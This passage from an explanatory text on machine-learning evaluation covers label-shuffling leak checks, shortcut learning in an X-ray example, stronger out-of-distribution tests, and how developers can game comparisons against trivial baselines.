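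Shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire procedure would expose this leak, because the score would stay high. It would not expose an input recorded after the outcome, such as a drug prescribed because of the diagnosis, because shuffling also breaks the link between that input and the label. As another check, Inoshita treats a score clearly above the estimated ceiling as a warning of leaked labels, a wrong ceiling or mismatched scoring rules.

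Comparing a model with a constant baseline may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut uses information that is in the inputs. Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 chest X-rays, and 80% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia, compared with 20% of the second's. A classifier that reads only the hospital's marker on each X-ray is right 80% of the time, while any constant answer is right 50% of the time. At a third hospital with a different marker, the classifier may do no better than guessing.

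Once someone suspects a shortcut, they can use it as the baseline. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would also be 80% accurate, which would show that the classifier adds no accuracy beyond the shortcut. But this works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

### The case for stronger tests

Because baselines have limits, it is better to rely on other tests for any claim about what a model has learned. Evaluators can test the X-ray classifier at a new hospital, or cover the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can also read individual cases, as with the models that answered reading questions with the first word of the passage. Another option is to test on data from a later period. The life-outcome models were tested on only one cohort of children, so the evaluation did not include patterns that change over time.

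These tests usually take more resources than a comparison with a baseline, which can refute a claim before anyone runs them. The full set of life-outcome models took 959 hours of computing, while the baseline needed one small regression per outcome. If a forecasting model has a higher error than copying the last value, we can reject the claim that its forecasts are more accurate than copying without collecting new data. Rejecting that claim doesn't show that the model learned nothing.

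Stronger tests need baselines as well, because a classifier that always outputs "no" passes any test that measures only whether behaviour is stable. A sensible order is to run the trivial baselines first, then use changed data to test both the baselines and the models that beat them.

### Optimising the comparison itself

If developers choose or train models to beat a particular baseline, the comparison becomes another metric that they can exploit. Suppose the baseline always predicts no change, and the true change is +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%. The table compares three constant forecasts by their squared-error skill and by how often each is closer than the baseline to the true change.

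| Forecast | Cases in which it beats the baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 70% | 0.008 |
| +0.4 | 70% | 0.16 |
| +1 | 70% | −0.20 |

A developer who maximises the share of wins has no reason to prefer the forecast of +0.4 to the other two, even though one of them barely differs from the baseline and the other is worse than it. All three forecasts are also constant, so a model with a high win rate against a constant baseline may still be a constant predictor itself.

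Changing the test can have a similar effect. If a benchmark maker deletes every yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "no", the "always no" baseline scores zero, but "always yes" scores 100%. In a world model, the encoder can raise lift by adding a step counter, which the copying baseline gets wrong.

Evaluators can make this kind of optimisation harder by scoring the final model on new cases against several baselines, including some that the developers did not use when choosing the model.
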